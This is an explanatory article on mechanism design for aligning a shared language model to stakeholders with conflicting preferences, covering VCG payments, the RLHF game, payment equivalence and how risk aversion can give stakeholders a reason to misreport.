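# When realistic stakeholders break the guarantees of incentive compatible alignment mechanisms

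## What an incentive compatible alignment mechanism promises

An incentive compatible alignment mechanism is a procedure for making one AI system serve several people or groups who want different things from it. Each of these stakeholders reports what it wants, and a rule fixed in advance, the mechanism, turns the reports into an outcome (a trained model, or a choice among models) and, in some designs, a payment charged to each stakeholder. The mechanism is incentive compatible when no stakeholder can gain by misreporting. The strongest common version of this property, called dominant-strategy incentive compatibility or strategy-proofness, requires a truthful report to be at least as good for a stakeholder as any other report, whatever the others report, so stakeholders have no reason to guess each other's reports.

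The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules for auctions, elections and public projects when participants know things the organiser does not. Researchers began applying it to large language models around 2023. The resulting theorems assume participants who can pay whatever the rules require, value every dollar equally, know their own values without needing to know anyone else's, and act on their best strategy. Some designs also require participants to be indifferent to risk. Hospitals, ministries and companies do not reliably meet these assumptions, so the practical worth of the mechanisms depends on how far their guarantees hold when the assumptions fail.

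The incentives here are those of the people who supply the preferences. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a separate problem, in which the AI system is the party with unknown preferences and capabilities.

### How human judgments become a model's behaviour

The usual way to teach a language model what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It rests on a simple asymmetry: people find it hard to write down what a good answer is and fairly easy to recognise one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a function that gives any response a numerical score. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry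 model, is that the chance of an annotator preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The developer then trains the language model to maximise the reward score of its responses minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution over responses is from the starting model's. Under this penalty, the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r(y)}$, where $r(y)$ is the response's reward score and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. A change in a reward score therefore directly changes the model's behaviour, and when $\beta$ is large, a small change in score has a large effect.

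This works well enough when annotators broadly agree, but when they don't, the standard method treats their conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared truth. Halpern and colleagues argue that fitting a single reward model to people who really disagree is a form of preference aggregation, in effect a vote under a rule nobody chose. Under ideal conditions, that rule is the Borda count, which ranks each response by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, likewise find that RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to combine preferences.

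One remedy is to keep a separate reward model for each group and combine them by an explicit rule. This represents the disagreement more faithfully, but a group that knows the rule can work out which report would move the shared model toward its own preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes more generally that feedback is "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed", so incentives matter before any reward model exists.

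People distort their reports when influence or money is at stake. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, cite weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain so that their predictions count for more in a combined forecast, and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who lie on screening questions to reach better-paid tasks. Neither case involves training a language model on group preferences, so these examples show little beyond a motive to misreport.

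### Three hospitals and one assistant

Suppose three hospitals, North, East and South, want to share one AI assistant that answers patients' medical questions, because training one for each would cost too much. The provider can deliver one of three versions. Cautious refers almost every question to a clinician, Permissive answers most questions itself, and Balanced is between the two. Each hospital knows how much each version would be worth to it, in thousands of dollars.

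| | Cautious | Balanced | Permissive | VCG payment | Value of Balanced minus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 60 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| East | 0 | 35 | 50 | 0 | 35 |
| South | 10 | 30 | 45 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 105 | 95 | 30 | 75 |

If the provider picks the version with the highest reported total, it picks Balanced, at 105, when the reports are honest. But East prefers Permissive, and can get it by claiming that Balanced is worth 20 to it instead of 35. The reported total for Balanced then drops to 90, and Permissive wins with 95. East and South each gain 15, North loses 40, and the three hospitals together are 10 worse off.

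The standard cure is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, which takes its name from three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss that its presence causes the others. Write $b_i(x)$ for the value participant $i$ reports for outcome $x$, and $x^*$ for the winning outcome. The payment is

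$$p_i = \max_x \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} b_j(x^*)$$

The first term is the best the others could have done without $i$, and the second is what they get when $i$ participates.

Without North, East and South would choose Permissive, which is worth 95 to the two of them. With North, they get Balanced, which is worth 65 to them. North pays the difference of 30 and keeps a net benefit of 10. Economists call North pivotal because its report changes the outcome. South is not pivotal, because North and East alone would also choose Balanced. Without East, Cautious and Balanced would tie, each worth a combined 70 to North and South. They still get 70 from Balanced when East takes part, so East pays nothing.

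If East tells the same lie under VCG, Permissive still wins, but East must pay 25, because North and South could have had a combined 70 without East and now have 45. The outcome is worth 50 to East, so it is left with 25, whereas honesty would have left it with 35. Under VCG, no hospital can gain by lying, whatever the other two say, as long as each hospital cares only about value minus payment.

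### The RLHF game

Real training involves a practically endless space of possible models, and groups with views about every possible response. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), published in 2025 by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, extends VCG to this setting, which it calls the RLHF game. One of the paper's examples of such groups is a set of hospitals in one city, with different specialities and a broadly shared purpose.

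There are $n$ groups and one provider. Group $i$ has $w_i$ members who share the same preferences, which a reward model $rm_i$ represents. Both the reward model and the group size are private, so a group can lie about what it wants and about how many people want it. The value of a model to one member is the average reward of the responses the model produces:

$$v_i(\theta) = \sum_x \mathrm{LLM}_\theta(x)\, rm_i(x)$$

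Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\mathrm{LLM}_\theta(x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $x$ to the prompt. Sun and colleagues normalise the rewards so that each group's scores are non-negative and either add up to one or have a maximum of one, so a group cannot win just by multiplying all its scores by a thousand.

The provider announces a training rule and a payment rule, collects the reports, and trains the model that maximises

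$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i(\theta) \;-\; D_f\big(\mathrm{LLM}_\theta \,\|\, \mathrm{LLM}_{\text{init}}\big)$$

The sum is the total reported value across all members of all groups. The second term penalizes moving away from the initial model, and $D_f$ can be any of a family of distance measures that includes the KL divergence. Each group's utility is its total value minus its payment, $w_i v_i(\theta) - p_i$. Economists call this quasi-linear utility, which means that a dollar counts the same however rich the group is and however much it has already paid.

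Sun and colleagues prove that if the provider charges nothing, a group can usually gain by lying about its preferences. The result covers any group that likes some responses more than others and assigns every response a positive value. Such a group can always raise its average reward by understating the value of the response it likes least and, if scores must add up to one, adding the difference to its favourite. The trained model then produces the disliked response less often and every other response more often. The lie works whatever the other groups report, so the group doesn't need to know anything about them. A group that values every response equally gains nothing from lying.

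A small example shows how much a group can gain by misreporting its values. Suppose there are two groups of one member each, and two possible responses, A and B, which the initial model gives equally often. The first group values A at 1 and B at 0.4, and the second group has the opposite values. The penalty for moving away from the initial model is the KL divergence with weight one. If both groups report honestly, their preferences cancel out, the model doesn't change, and each group gets an expected value of 0.7. If the first group claims that B is worth 0 to it, the trained model gives A about 60 percent of the time. The first group's true expected value rises to 0.76 and the second group's falls to 0.64, so the model has moved away from its starting point without increasing their total value.

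If a group's least favourite response already scores zero, the group cannot lower that score. For this case, Sun and colleagues prove a weaker result, which requires a suitably smooth penalty. They show that if the group's value changes at a nonzero rate as any reported score changes slightly, some misreport gives the group more value than the truth does. They argue that this condition will nearly always hold, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

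A VCG payment that includes the training penalty removes the gain from lying. The provider computes the best achievable value of the objective for everyone except group $i$, subtracts the value the others get from the final model, and charges group $i$ the difference. Both values include the penalty. Sun and colleagues prove that under this rule, truthfully reporting both preferences and size is a dominant strategy, payments are never negative, and an honest group's net benefit is never negative. In the two-group case above, the lie raises the first group's payment from about 0.04 to about 0.12 and lowers its net benefit from 0.66 to 0.64.

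Calculating the payments takes a lot of computation. To find out how the other groups would have fared without group $i$, the provider in principle has to train a second model without that group, so three hospitals require four training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use checkpoints saved during the main run in place of the missing models. This requires no extra training but breaks the strict guarantee, because the checkpoints themselves depend on group $i$'s report. Or the provider can train the missing models only part of the way. This keeps the guarantee in theory, but some payments may be negative, meaning the provider may owe money to a group.

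### What the simulation tested

Sun and colleagues also ran the mechanism on real models built from Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. In a general assistant task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In a task summarising Reddit posts, the first group cared about faithfulness to the source and the second about the quality of the summary. Group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To reduce training, the researchers trained one model on each reward, blended these models into a set of hybrids, and used the mechanism to choose the best hybrid.

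The experiments tested two kinds of lie. In the simpler one, a group multiplies its reported size by some factor. The subtler one requires some knowledge of the other group: the lying group exaggerates the difference between the two groups' reward models, so that whatever the other group likes looks worse. Both lies increased the value the lying group got from the final model, so both would have benefited it if there were no payments. With payments, the amount the group owed rose by at least as much as the value it gained, and truthful reporting gave the highest net benefit in every configuration tested.

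In an additional run with three groups, groups of 4, 5 and 3 members wanted helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. When the first group claimed three times its true size, the value it got from the model rose from 1.05 to 4.00, but its net benefit fell from 0.43 to −2.51 and total welfare fell from 6.94 to 4.00. Claiming one and a half times its true size changed nothing, because the mechanism picked the same hybrid. The lie from the proof, understating the least liked response, was also tested on 100,000 randomly generated games with no language model. On average, it raised the liar's value and lowered its net benefit at each of the seven strengths tested.

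The experiments are useful mainly as evidence that groups can gain by lying when they are not charged for the model, and that very simple lies are enough. The success of the payments is less informative. If the mechanism picks the best of a fixed set of models and computes the payments exactly, the theorem already implies that honest reporting will do best, so the experiments test the calculation more than the idea. They tried only a few lies, and the other groups always reported honestly. No human took part. Reward models stood in for the groups, so the experiments did not test the effects of budget concerns, misunderstood rules or collusion.

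### Other designs

The RLHF game is the most fully worked-out version for groups that share a model. One early predecessor was *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023). In its setting, two firms, say an airline and a resort, each have a language model that writes their adverts, and each bids for influence over a joint advert. The auction runs token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and blends the two models' probabilities for the next token according to the bids. Payments follow the logic of a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Dütting and colleagues assume that each firm hands over its true model and may be strategic only about its bid, so their design does not address the misreporting of preferences, which is the whole difficulty for the hospitals.

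Another early design for advertisers, *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024), does account for preferences. It gives each advertiser a reward function over whole replies and balances these rewards against the distance from a reference model that writes useful answers, much as the RLHF game does. The experiments used 50 synthetic user queries, each with two interested advertisers.

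*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) took an early step closer to ordinary RLHF by treating individual annotators as the strategic parties. Each annotator reports how strongly they favour each candidate answer, as a probability. The paper gives an example in which an annotator gains by exaggerating. One annotator favours the first answer 60 to 40, and everyone else favours the second 80 to 20. Under a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales, honest reports give the first answer one third and the second two thirds. If the lone annotator instead reports 87 percent for the first answer, the group result becomes 60 to 40, which is that annotator's true opinion. The proposed remedy is a VCG-style charge equal to the extra distance the annotator puts between the result and everyone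 else's opinions. Park and colleagues concede that most RLHF schemes charge annotators nothing, and suggest that a government could collect the charge through taxes or a large company through lower pay.

Some more recent mechanisms do not require people to put a number on what an outcome is worth to them, which people often cannot do. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) ask each participant only which of two options he or she prefers, estimate the underlying costs from $K$ such answers, and compute VCG payments from the estimates. The guarantee is approximate because the estimates contain errors, but the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. They tested the mechanism in a simulated electricity market that pays households to shift their heating and cooling. After 1,000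 questions per household, the largest gain from the lies they tried was 0.03 under VCG, against 0.22 when the planner paid households what they appeared to ask for. Sun and colleagues have a similar bound for their own game. If noise shifts each reward score by at most $\epsilon$, a group of $w_i$ members can gain at most $2 w_i \epsilon$ by misreporting its preferences.

Hao and Duan object that most payment designs for language models treat reporting as a single event, whereas real providers retrain repeatedly, which gives participants time to build up influence. They use no payments and instead adjust each participant's weight by past accuracy, which works only when the correct answer eventually becomes known, as it does with traffic reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues also avoid payments, using votes and random selection. The designs of Park, Sun and Landolt and their colleagues all use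 payments. All three assume that a participant's utility is a sum in which money enters one for one, and their proofs of truthfulness depend on this assumption.

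## Why truth-telling is optimal on paper, and what the proofs assume

### A menu of prices

The proof that no hospital can gain by lying under VCG starts by treating the payment rule as a list of prices. Suppose East and South have already reported, and their combined values are 10 for Cautious, 65 for Balanced and 95 for Permissive. North pays for any loss it causes them, so it would owe 85 for Cautious, 30 for Balanced and nothing for Permissive. North's report determines which version is chosen but has no effect on these prices.

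| Version | Value to North | Menu price | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 85 | −25 |
| Balanced | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Permissive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Balanced is North's best buy, and an honest report makes the mechanism choose it. To see why this always happens, write $S(x)$ for the total value East and South report for version $x$, and $M$ for the largest of these totals, here 95. North's price for $x$ is $t(x) = M - S(x)$. If North reports values $b(x)$, the mechanism picks the version with the highest total, which is

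$$b(x) + S(x) = \big[\,b(x) - t(x)\,\big] + M$$

North cannot change $M$, so the version with the highest total is also the one with the highest reported value minus price. If North reports its true values, that is the version it would have picked for itself. A lie either gets North the same version at the same price or moves it to another version on the same menu. For instance, if North claims that Cautious is worth 100, it gets Cautious, pays 85 and loses 25. This holds whether or not East and South told the truth.

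On their own menus, East would pay nothing for Cautious or Balanced and 25 for Permissive, and South would pay 15, 0 and 25. Balanced is the best item on all three hospitals' menus, as incentive compatibility requires. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) restates the well-known result that a mechanism that doesn't randomise is dominant-strategy incentive compatible exactly when nobody's report affects their own menu prices and the chosen outcome is the best item on everybody's menu. Making one outcome the best item on every menu is harder than writing prices that ignore a participant's own report. VCG does it because, up to a constant, value minus price is the same sum for every honest participant.

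Sun and colleagues prove that truth-telling is optimal in the RLHF game in the same way, except that the menu has an entry for every possible model. In the example with two groups and two responses, the free item is the model the second group would train on its own, which gives response A about 35 percent of the time. The first group would get a net benefit of 0.61 from that model, less than the 0.66 it gets by reporting honestly.

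The guarantee also holds if the provider only partly trains the comparison models. Partial training lowers the price of every item on a group's menu by the same amount, so the best item stays the best.

### What each step assumes

| Step of the proof | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| North's report does not affect its menu prices | Private values, one identity each, no coordination |
| The mechanism ranks versions by value minus price | Quasi-linear utility |
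| North ranks them the same way and can pay | Enough money, and risk neutrality if outcomes are random |
| North sees that honesty gets it the best item | Rationality |

Participants have private values when they have all the information relevant to their own preferences (Chung and Ely, 2019, *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions*). Hospitals may lack some of that information. If North holds safety data that would change what Permissive is worth to South, then South's true values depend on what North discloses, and so do the prices North should face. The identity assumption fails if a hospital registers a second, fictitious hospital, because it then writes some of the reports that set its own prices. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, lists this weakness alongside collusion. East and South, for example, could agree to exaggerate together, each making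 the other's favourite cheaper.

Ma and colleagues call quasi-linearity a strong assumption, and note that budget limits, wealth effects and risk aversion can violate it. The menu characterisation still holds without it, because it applies to anyone who prefers paying less to paying more. But the mechanism can no longer reliably identify the best item for each person. If a large bill hurts North more than proportionately, subtracting the price from the value gives the wrong ranking, and the mechanism may pick an item North would not have chosen.

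The hospital example doesn't require risk neutrality. Whatever the others report, honesty gives North at least as much net benefit as a lie, so even a risk-averse hospital has no reason to lie if it prefers more net benefit to less. Risk neutrality matters when the mechanism draws the outcome by lottery and is truthful only in expectation. Ability to pay matters with or without a lottery. An honest hospital's VCG bill never exceeds the value it gets, but an assistant worth 40 to North in better care may not bring in the cash to pay a bill of 30.

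Rationality may not be the safest assumption, even though the proof is only half a page long, because North never sees the menu. It fills in a form and later receives a decision and a bill. To report honestly out of self-interest, it has to work out the argument above or trust someone who has.

The proof also requires the provider to find the outcome with the highest total. According to the Stanford chapter, this can be computationally intractable when there are very many possible outcomes. A provider that settles for a fairly good model may pick one that isn't the best option on some group's menu, and that group might then do better with a different report. Choosing the best of a fixed list of models, as Sun and colleagues did in their experiments, avoids this problem.

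### Revenue equivalence

North may accept all of this and still resent paying 30 for a version that its two partners like less than Permissive. It may also ask whether another payment rule would keep everyone honest and charge less. Economists first answered this kind of question for auctions. In 1981 Roger Myerson, and separately John Riley and William Samuelson, showed that auctions with very different rules often earn the seller the same amount on average.

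Two bidders want the same item. Each knows what it is worth to them, and the two values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the loser's bid, and bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. The seller's average revenue is therefore the average of the lower value, 1/3.

In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, so an honest bidder can never profit. Suppose the other bidder always bids half their value. Then a bid of $b$, up to one half, wins with probability $2b$, and a bidder with value $v$ expects to gain

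$$2b\,(v - b)$$

This is largest at $b = v/2$, so bidding half one's value is the best response to a rival who does the same, which makes it an equilibrium. The higher of the two values averages 2/3 and the winner pays half of it, so the seller again earns 1/3 on average.

The agreement goes deeper than the average. In both auctions a bidder with value $v$ wins with probability $v$ and pays $v/2$ on average after winning, so the expected payment is $v^2/2$ for every possible value. Myerson's theorem explains why. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) gives it as two conditions for dominant-strategy truthfulness: a bidder's chance of winning, $x(v)$, must never fall as their value rises, and the payment must satisfy

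$$p(v) = v\,x(v) - \int_0^v x(z)\,dz + p(0)$$

The same formula holds for expected payments when truth-telling is optimal only on average. If $x(v) = v$ and a bidder with value zero pays nothing, the formula gives a payment of $v^2/2$.

The formula holds because bidders with nearly equal values can imitate each other. A bidder who values the item at 0.50 could behave like one who values it at 0.49, and vice versa. A truthful rule has to make both imitations unprofitable. These two requirements set an upper and a lower limit on the difference between the two bidders' payments, and the limits meet as the values get closer. Once the seller has decided who wins in each case, the only remaining choice is $p(0)$, the payment of a bidder with value zero.

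A seller who wants more money must therefore change who wins. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a minimum price of 0.5 with the same two bidders. Average revenue rises from 1/3 to 5/12, but a quarter of the time both values are below the minimum and nobody gets the item. Revenue equivalence also requires the bidders to be risk-neutral and their values to be independent. Honesty is optimal in a second-price auction without either condition.

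### Payment equivalence in the RLHF game

A training rule has the corresponding property, payment equivalence, if any two payment rules that make it truthful differ, for each group, only by an amount that does not depend on that group's report. In terms of the menu, the provider can raise or lower every price by the same amount but can't change the price differences between items.

Whether this holds depends on which types of participant are possible. Suppose the only options are Balanced and Permissive, and North prefers Balanced, which costs East and South 30. The welfare-maximising rule is to pick Balanced if it is worth at least 30 to North. If North's value could be any amount from 0 to 60, and Permissive is free, the price of Balanced must be exactly 30. At a price of 25, North would exaggerate a value of 27 to get Balanced. At 35, it would understate a value of 32 to avoid paying.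 But if everyone knows that North's value is either 10 or 40, any price between 10 and 40 keeps North honest, including prices well below the VCG price of 30. This is because North can no longer have a value between the price and 30, where it would gain by lying.

A set with no such gaps is called connected, meaning that you can move from any type to any other without leaving the set. Sun and colleagues first consider the case where each group has one member and everyone knows it, so groups report only their reward models. The possible reward models form a connected set, since any one can be blended gradually into any other. A textbook theorem then shows that payment equivalence holds for every training rule that some payments can make truthful. The same theorem covers the three hospitals if each could value each version at any amount from zero upwards.

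Private group sizes complicate the proof because sizes are whole numbers, so the set of possible types splits into separate pieces, one for each size. Sun and colleagues connect the pieces at the point where a group values every response equally, since the size of such a group has no effect on the trained model. A path from a group of three that wants brevity to a group of seven that wants detail can then flatten the first preference in small steps, change the size, and build up the new preference in small steps. At each small step, the requirement that truth-telling be optimal determines the change in payment to within a margin. This margin equals the change in the group's report multiplied by the resulting change in the model, summed over all responses. The total margin shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller, and changing the size adds nothing to it because the model stays the same.

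This argument holds only if the trained model changes continuously with the reports, without sudden jumps. Sun and colleagues prove that it does when the penalty for moving away from the initial model is the KL or chi-squared divergence. All welfare-maximising training rules with either penalty therefore have payment equivalence, even when groups can lie about their size.

The lower limit on payments follows almost at once. Any other truthful rule charges a group the VCG-style payment plus some amount that the group's report can't influence. A group that reports a flat reward model doesn't affect the result, so its VCG-style payment is zero and it pays only the extra amount. If payments may never be negative, that amount can't be negative either, so no report ever costs less than under the VCG-style rule. Sun and colleagues also prove a partial limit in the other direction. If honest groups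 must never lose by taking part, there are always some reports by the other groups for which the extra charge is close to zero. Their example is a group whose favourite response is one that the initial model almost never gives and everyone else dislikes. That group gets almost no value from the final model, so anything more than a tiny charge would leave it worse off for taking part.

The provider can therefore give North a discount only as a subsidy. If it cuts the price of Balanced from 30 to 18, it must also cut Cautious to 73 and Permissive to −12. If North had no preference at all, it would then receive 12 just for submitting a report. That money has to come from outside the mechanism, because the provider can't simply redistribute payments among the hospitals. Suppose it splits North's 30 equally between East and South as compensation. East could report that Permissive is worth 54 to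 it instead of 50. Balanced would still win, by 105 to 99, but North's bill would rise to 34 and East's share from 15 to 17. A rebate preserves the incentive to report truthfully only if the hospital that receives it can't influence its size.

A designer who finds the payments too high and has no subsidy to offer must change the training rule. At the extreme, a rule that ignores the reports is truthful without payments but useless for combining preferences. With less drastic changes, the designer must check whether any payments can make the new rule truthful. Sun and colleagues point out that the VCG construction needs an objective that is a sum over groups, so it doesn't work for rules that maximise the product of the groups' values or the value of the worst-off group. The general test is cycle monotonicity, which applies to every chain of possible types that returns to its starting point.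 The test measures how much more each type values its own outcome than the previous type's outcome, and the sum of these differences around the chain must never be negative. Sun and colleagues describe this condition as complex to check and leave the search for a simpler one to future work.

### Truthful on average

Another way to look for cheaper or better mechanisms is to accept a weaker guarantee that honesty is optimal. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if telling the truth is best for a participant on average, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others are honest. Telling the truth doesn't have to be best regardless of what the others report.

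A version of the first-price auction illustrates the difference. The auctioneer asks two bidders for their values, gives the item to whoever reports more, and charges the winner half of the reported value. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, honest reporting is optimal on average, because the auctioneer already makes the equilibrium bid for each bidder. But a bidder with a value of 0.8 who learns that the rival has reported 0.2 would do much better to report 0.21 and pay about 0.1 instead of 0.4. Honesty also stops being optimal for a bidder who thinks low values are more common than high ones. The guarantee requires everyone to share the correct beliefs, and three hospitals choosing a new kind of assistant have little past experience to base those beliefs on.

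In some settings, a mechanism can provide the stronger dominant-strategy guarantee without lowering anyone's expected utility. *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* (Manelli and Vincent, 2010) proves that any Bayesian auction mechanism can be replaced by a dominant-strategy one that gives each bidder, at each possible value, the same expected chance of trading and the same expected payment. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) extends the result to general collective decisions. In this case, the replacement mechanism gives every type of participant the same expected utility and produces the same expected total surplus, though it may choose different outcomes in particular cases.

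They illustrate the method with two bidders, each equally likely to have a low or a high value. Suppose each bidder gets the item with probability 1/2 when the two values match and 1/4 when they differ. Against a low rival, a bidder's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/4 as their own value rises from low to high, so no payments can make honesty a dominant strategy. But averaged over the rival's values, the chance is 3/8 for both types, which is compatible with honesty on average. The method shifts probability between the four cases until each bidder gets the item with probability 3/8 in all of them. This keeps the averages the same, and a bidder's chance no longer falls as their value rises.

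The equivalence requires linear utilities and types that are private, independent and one-dimensional, meaning that a single number captures all the differences between types. Gershkov and colleagues show by example that it can fail when any of these conditions is missing. In one example, a seller has two identical units and each bidder has separate values for a first and a second unit. The best Bayesian mechanism earns 191/45 on average, and the best dominant-strategy mechanism earns 190/45, about half a percent less.

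Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, has since shown exactly when the equivalence holds. For a given set of types and outcomes, it holds in every decision problem if and only if a single index accounts for all the differences in how the types compare outcomes. A failure requires at least three types and three outcomes, and with that many or more, almost all utility functions allow one. In Whitmeyer's example, the Bayesian mechanism produces an expected surplus of 2/3, while a dominant-strategy mechanism that gives each type the same expected utility as the Bayesian one can produce at most 5/9.

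The hospitals' values don't fit a single index, such as a taste for caution. Replacing Permissive with Balanced lowers the value to East and South by 15 each, so the index would have to treat them as the same type. But replacing Permissive with Cautious lowers it by 50 for East and only 35 for South. By Whitmeyer's theorem, participants with values like these will face some decisions in which a Bayesian mechanism has no dominant-strategy equivalent, although the choice of an assistant need not be one of them. Reward models, which score every response separately, are much further from one-dimensional. A designer who insists on dominant strategies in alignment may therefore be giving something up, though not total value in the RLHF game, where the VCG-style rule already maximises it net of the training penalty.

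Even where the equivalence holds, the replacement mechanism usually needs lotteries. In *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications*, Yang and Yang (2025) prove that, with two participants and two alternatives, a dominant-strategy mechanism without randomness can match the expected payoffs of a Bayesian mechanism only if both mechanisms already choose the same outcomes. Otherwise, making honesty a dominant strategy while keeping those payoffs requires drawing some outcomes at random. Gershkov and colleagues assume risk-neutral participants, who care only about the average result of such a draw. A hospital that also cares about how bad the result could be may have a reason to misreport.

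## Risk aversion

A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Economists describe this with a utility function $u$, which converts value minus payment into satisfaction. The function rises with money, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before, which makes it concave. With $u(w) = \sqrt{w}$, for example, a sure 100 gives a utility of 10, while a coin toss between 0 and 200 gives 7.07 on average, the same as a sure 50. For a risk-neutral person, $u$ is a straight line and the coin toss is as good as the sure 100.

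If the outcome $\omega$ is random, a risk-averse stakeholder wants the report that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,u\big(v(\omega) - p\big)\,\big]$$

where $v(\omega)$ is the true value of the outcome and $p$ is the payment. A mechanism that is truthful in expectation guarantees only that honesty maximises the average of $v(\omega) - p$. That can be a different report.

### Where it does no harm

Risk aversion gives the three hospitals no reason to lie under VCG, because any utility function that rises with money ranks the menu items in the same order as net gain. *Mechanism Design and Risk Aversion* (Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna, 2011) makes the same point about auctions and adds that the seller needn't know the bidders' utility functions.

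North's uncertainty about the other hospitals' reports doesn't matter either, because honesty is best whatever they report.

Some randomised mechanisms are safe too. Suppose the provider tosses a coin to decide which two of the three versions to offer, then runs VCG on that pair. Honesty is North's best strategy however the coin lands, so it is also best before the toss. Computer scientists call such a mechanism universally truthful. Honesty remains best whatever a stakeholder's attitude to risk, even if it likes to gamble, but requiring this property restricts the designer. For some allocation problems, universally truthful mechanisms that run in a reasonable time provably achieve less total value than mechanisms that are truthful only in expectation.

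### Where it gives a reason to lie

A trained language model is a kind of lottery, in which each user gets one draw from the possible responses. If a group cares only about the average reward, as Sun and colleagues assume, the finished model counts as a definite outcome, and risk aversion is as harmless as it was for North. But if the group is affected by the particular responses it gets, its outcome is still uncertain, and the VCG-style payment makes honesty optimal only on average.

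Take a single stakeholder that wants a certain response style, worth 50 to it (in thousands of dollars) if the style appears and nothing if it doesn't. The initial model never uses the style. The provider can train the model to use it with probability $x$, at a training penalty of $50x^2$. If the stakeholder reports a value of $b$, the provider maximises

$$b\,x - 50x^2$$

and so chooses $x = b/100$. Without the stakeholder, the provider would leave the model alone, so the VCG-style payment is the whole penalty, $50x^2$. The stakeholder has 20 in reserve, and its utility is $\sqrt{20 + \text{value} - \text{payment}}$.

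| Report | Chance of the style | Payment | Net gain if it appears | Net gain if not | Average net gain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (truth) | 0.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | −12.5 | 12.5 | 5.16 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 8 | 42 | −8 | 12 | 5.23 |

Honesty gives the highest average payoff, as the theorem guarantees. But lying cuts the loss in the bad case from 12.5 to 8, and this stakeholder values that more than the 0.5 lost on average. To them, the honest lottery is worth as much as a certain payment of about 6.6, and the dishonest one about 7.3. Their best report is roughly 39.5.

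Payments are meant to stop groups from exaggerating to get more influence. Here the stakeholder instead understates its value and gives up some influence, because it has to pay for that influence whether or not the model behaves as hoped. The effect shrinks as wealth grows. With 1,000 in reserve instead of 20, the square-root curve is almost straight over the relevant range, and the best report is almost exactly 50. If a rich hospital and a poor one cared equally about the assistant, the poor one would understate its value more, and the shared model would shift towards the rich one's preferences.

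### Insuring the stakeholder

Dughmi and Peres (2012), in *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss*, found a general repair that leaves the outcome rule alone and changes only the payments. They start from the idea that a risk-averse participant could take its gamble to a risk-neutral bank, which would swap it for a sure payment of the same average. The mechanism can act as the bank. If $v_i$ is the reported value and $p_i$ the old payment, the new payment is

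$$p_i'(\omega) = v_i(\omega) - \mathbb{E}\big[v_i - p_i\big]$$

An honest participant pays the value of whatever it gets, minus a fixed amount equal to its expected net gain. Its net gain is therefore the same however the draw turns out. For any report, the new payment has the same average as the old one.

In the example, the expected net gain from honesty is 12.5. An honest stakeholder now pays 37.5 if the style appears and receives 12.5 if it doesn't, so its net gain is 12.5 either way and its utility is 5.70. If the stakeholder reports 40 instead, the provider insures it as though the style were worth 40 to the stakeholder. It then pays 32 if the style appears, for a net gain of 18, and receives 8 if it doesn't. Its net gain averages 12 but still varies, and its utility is 5.64. Reporting 60 gives the same utility.

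The proof takes three steps. Write $G$ for the participant's net gain under the new payments if it is honest, and $G'$ for its net gain if it lies. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[u(G')] \;\le\; u\big(\mathbb{E}[G']\big) \;\le\; u\big(\mathbb{E}[G]\big) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[u(G)]$$

The first step follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that someone with a concave utility function never prefers a gamble to its average. The second holds because the original mechanism was truthful in expectation and the average payments haven't changed. The third holds because $G$ is not random. The argument doesn't depend on the exact shape of $u$, so the provider doesn't have to ask stakeholders how risk-averse they are. The argument does require that they not be risk-seeking, because Jensen's inequality reverses when utility is convex.

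Payment equivalence allows this repair because it fixes only the average payment for a report. The provider can still vary the bill with the response that the model actually gives.

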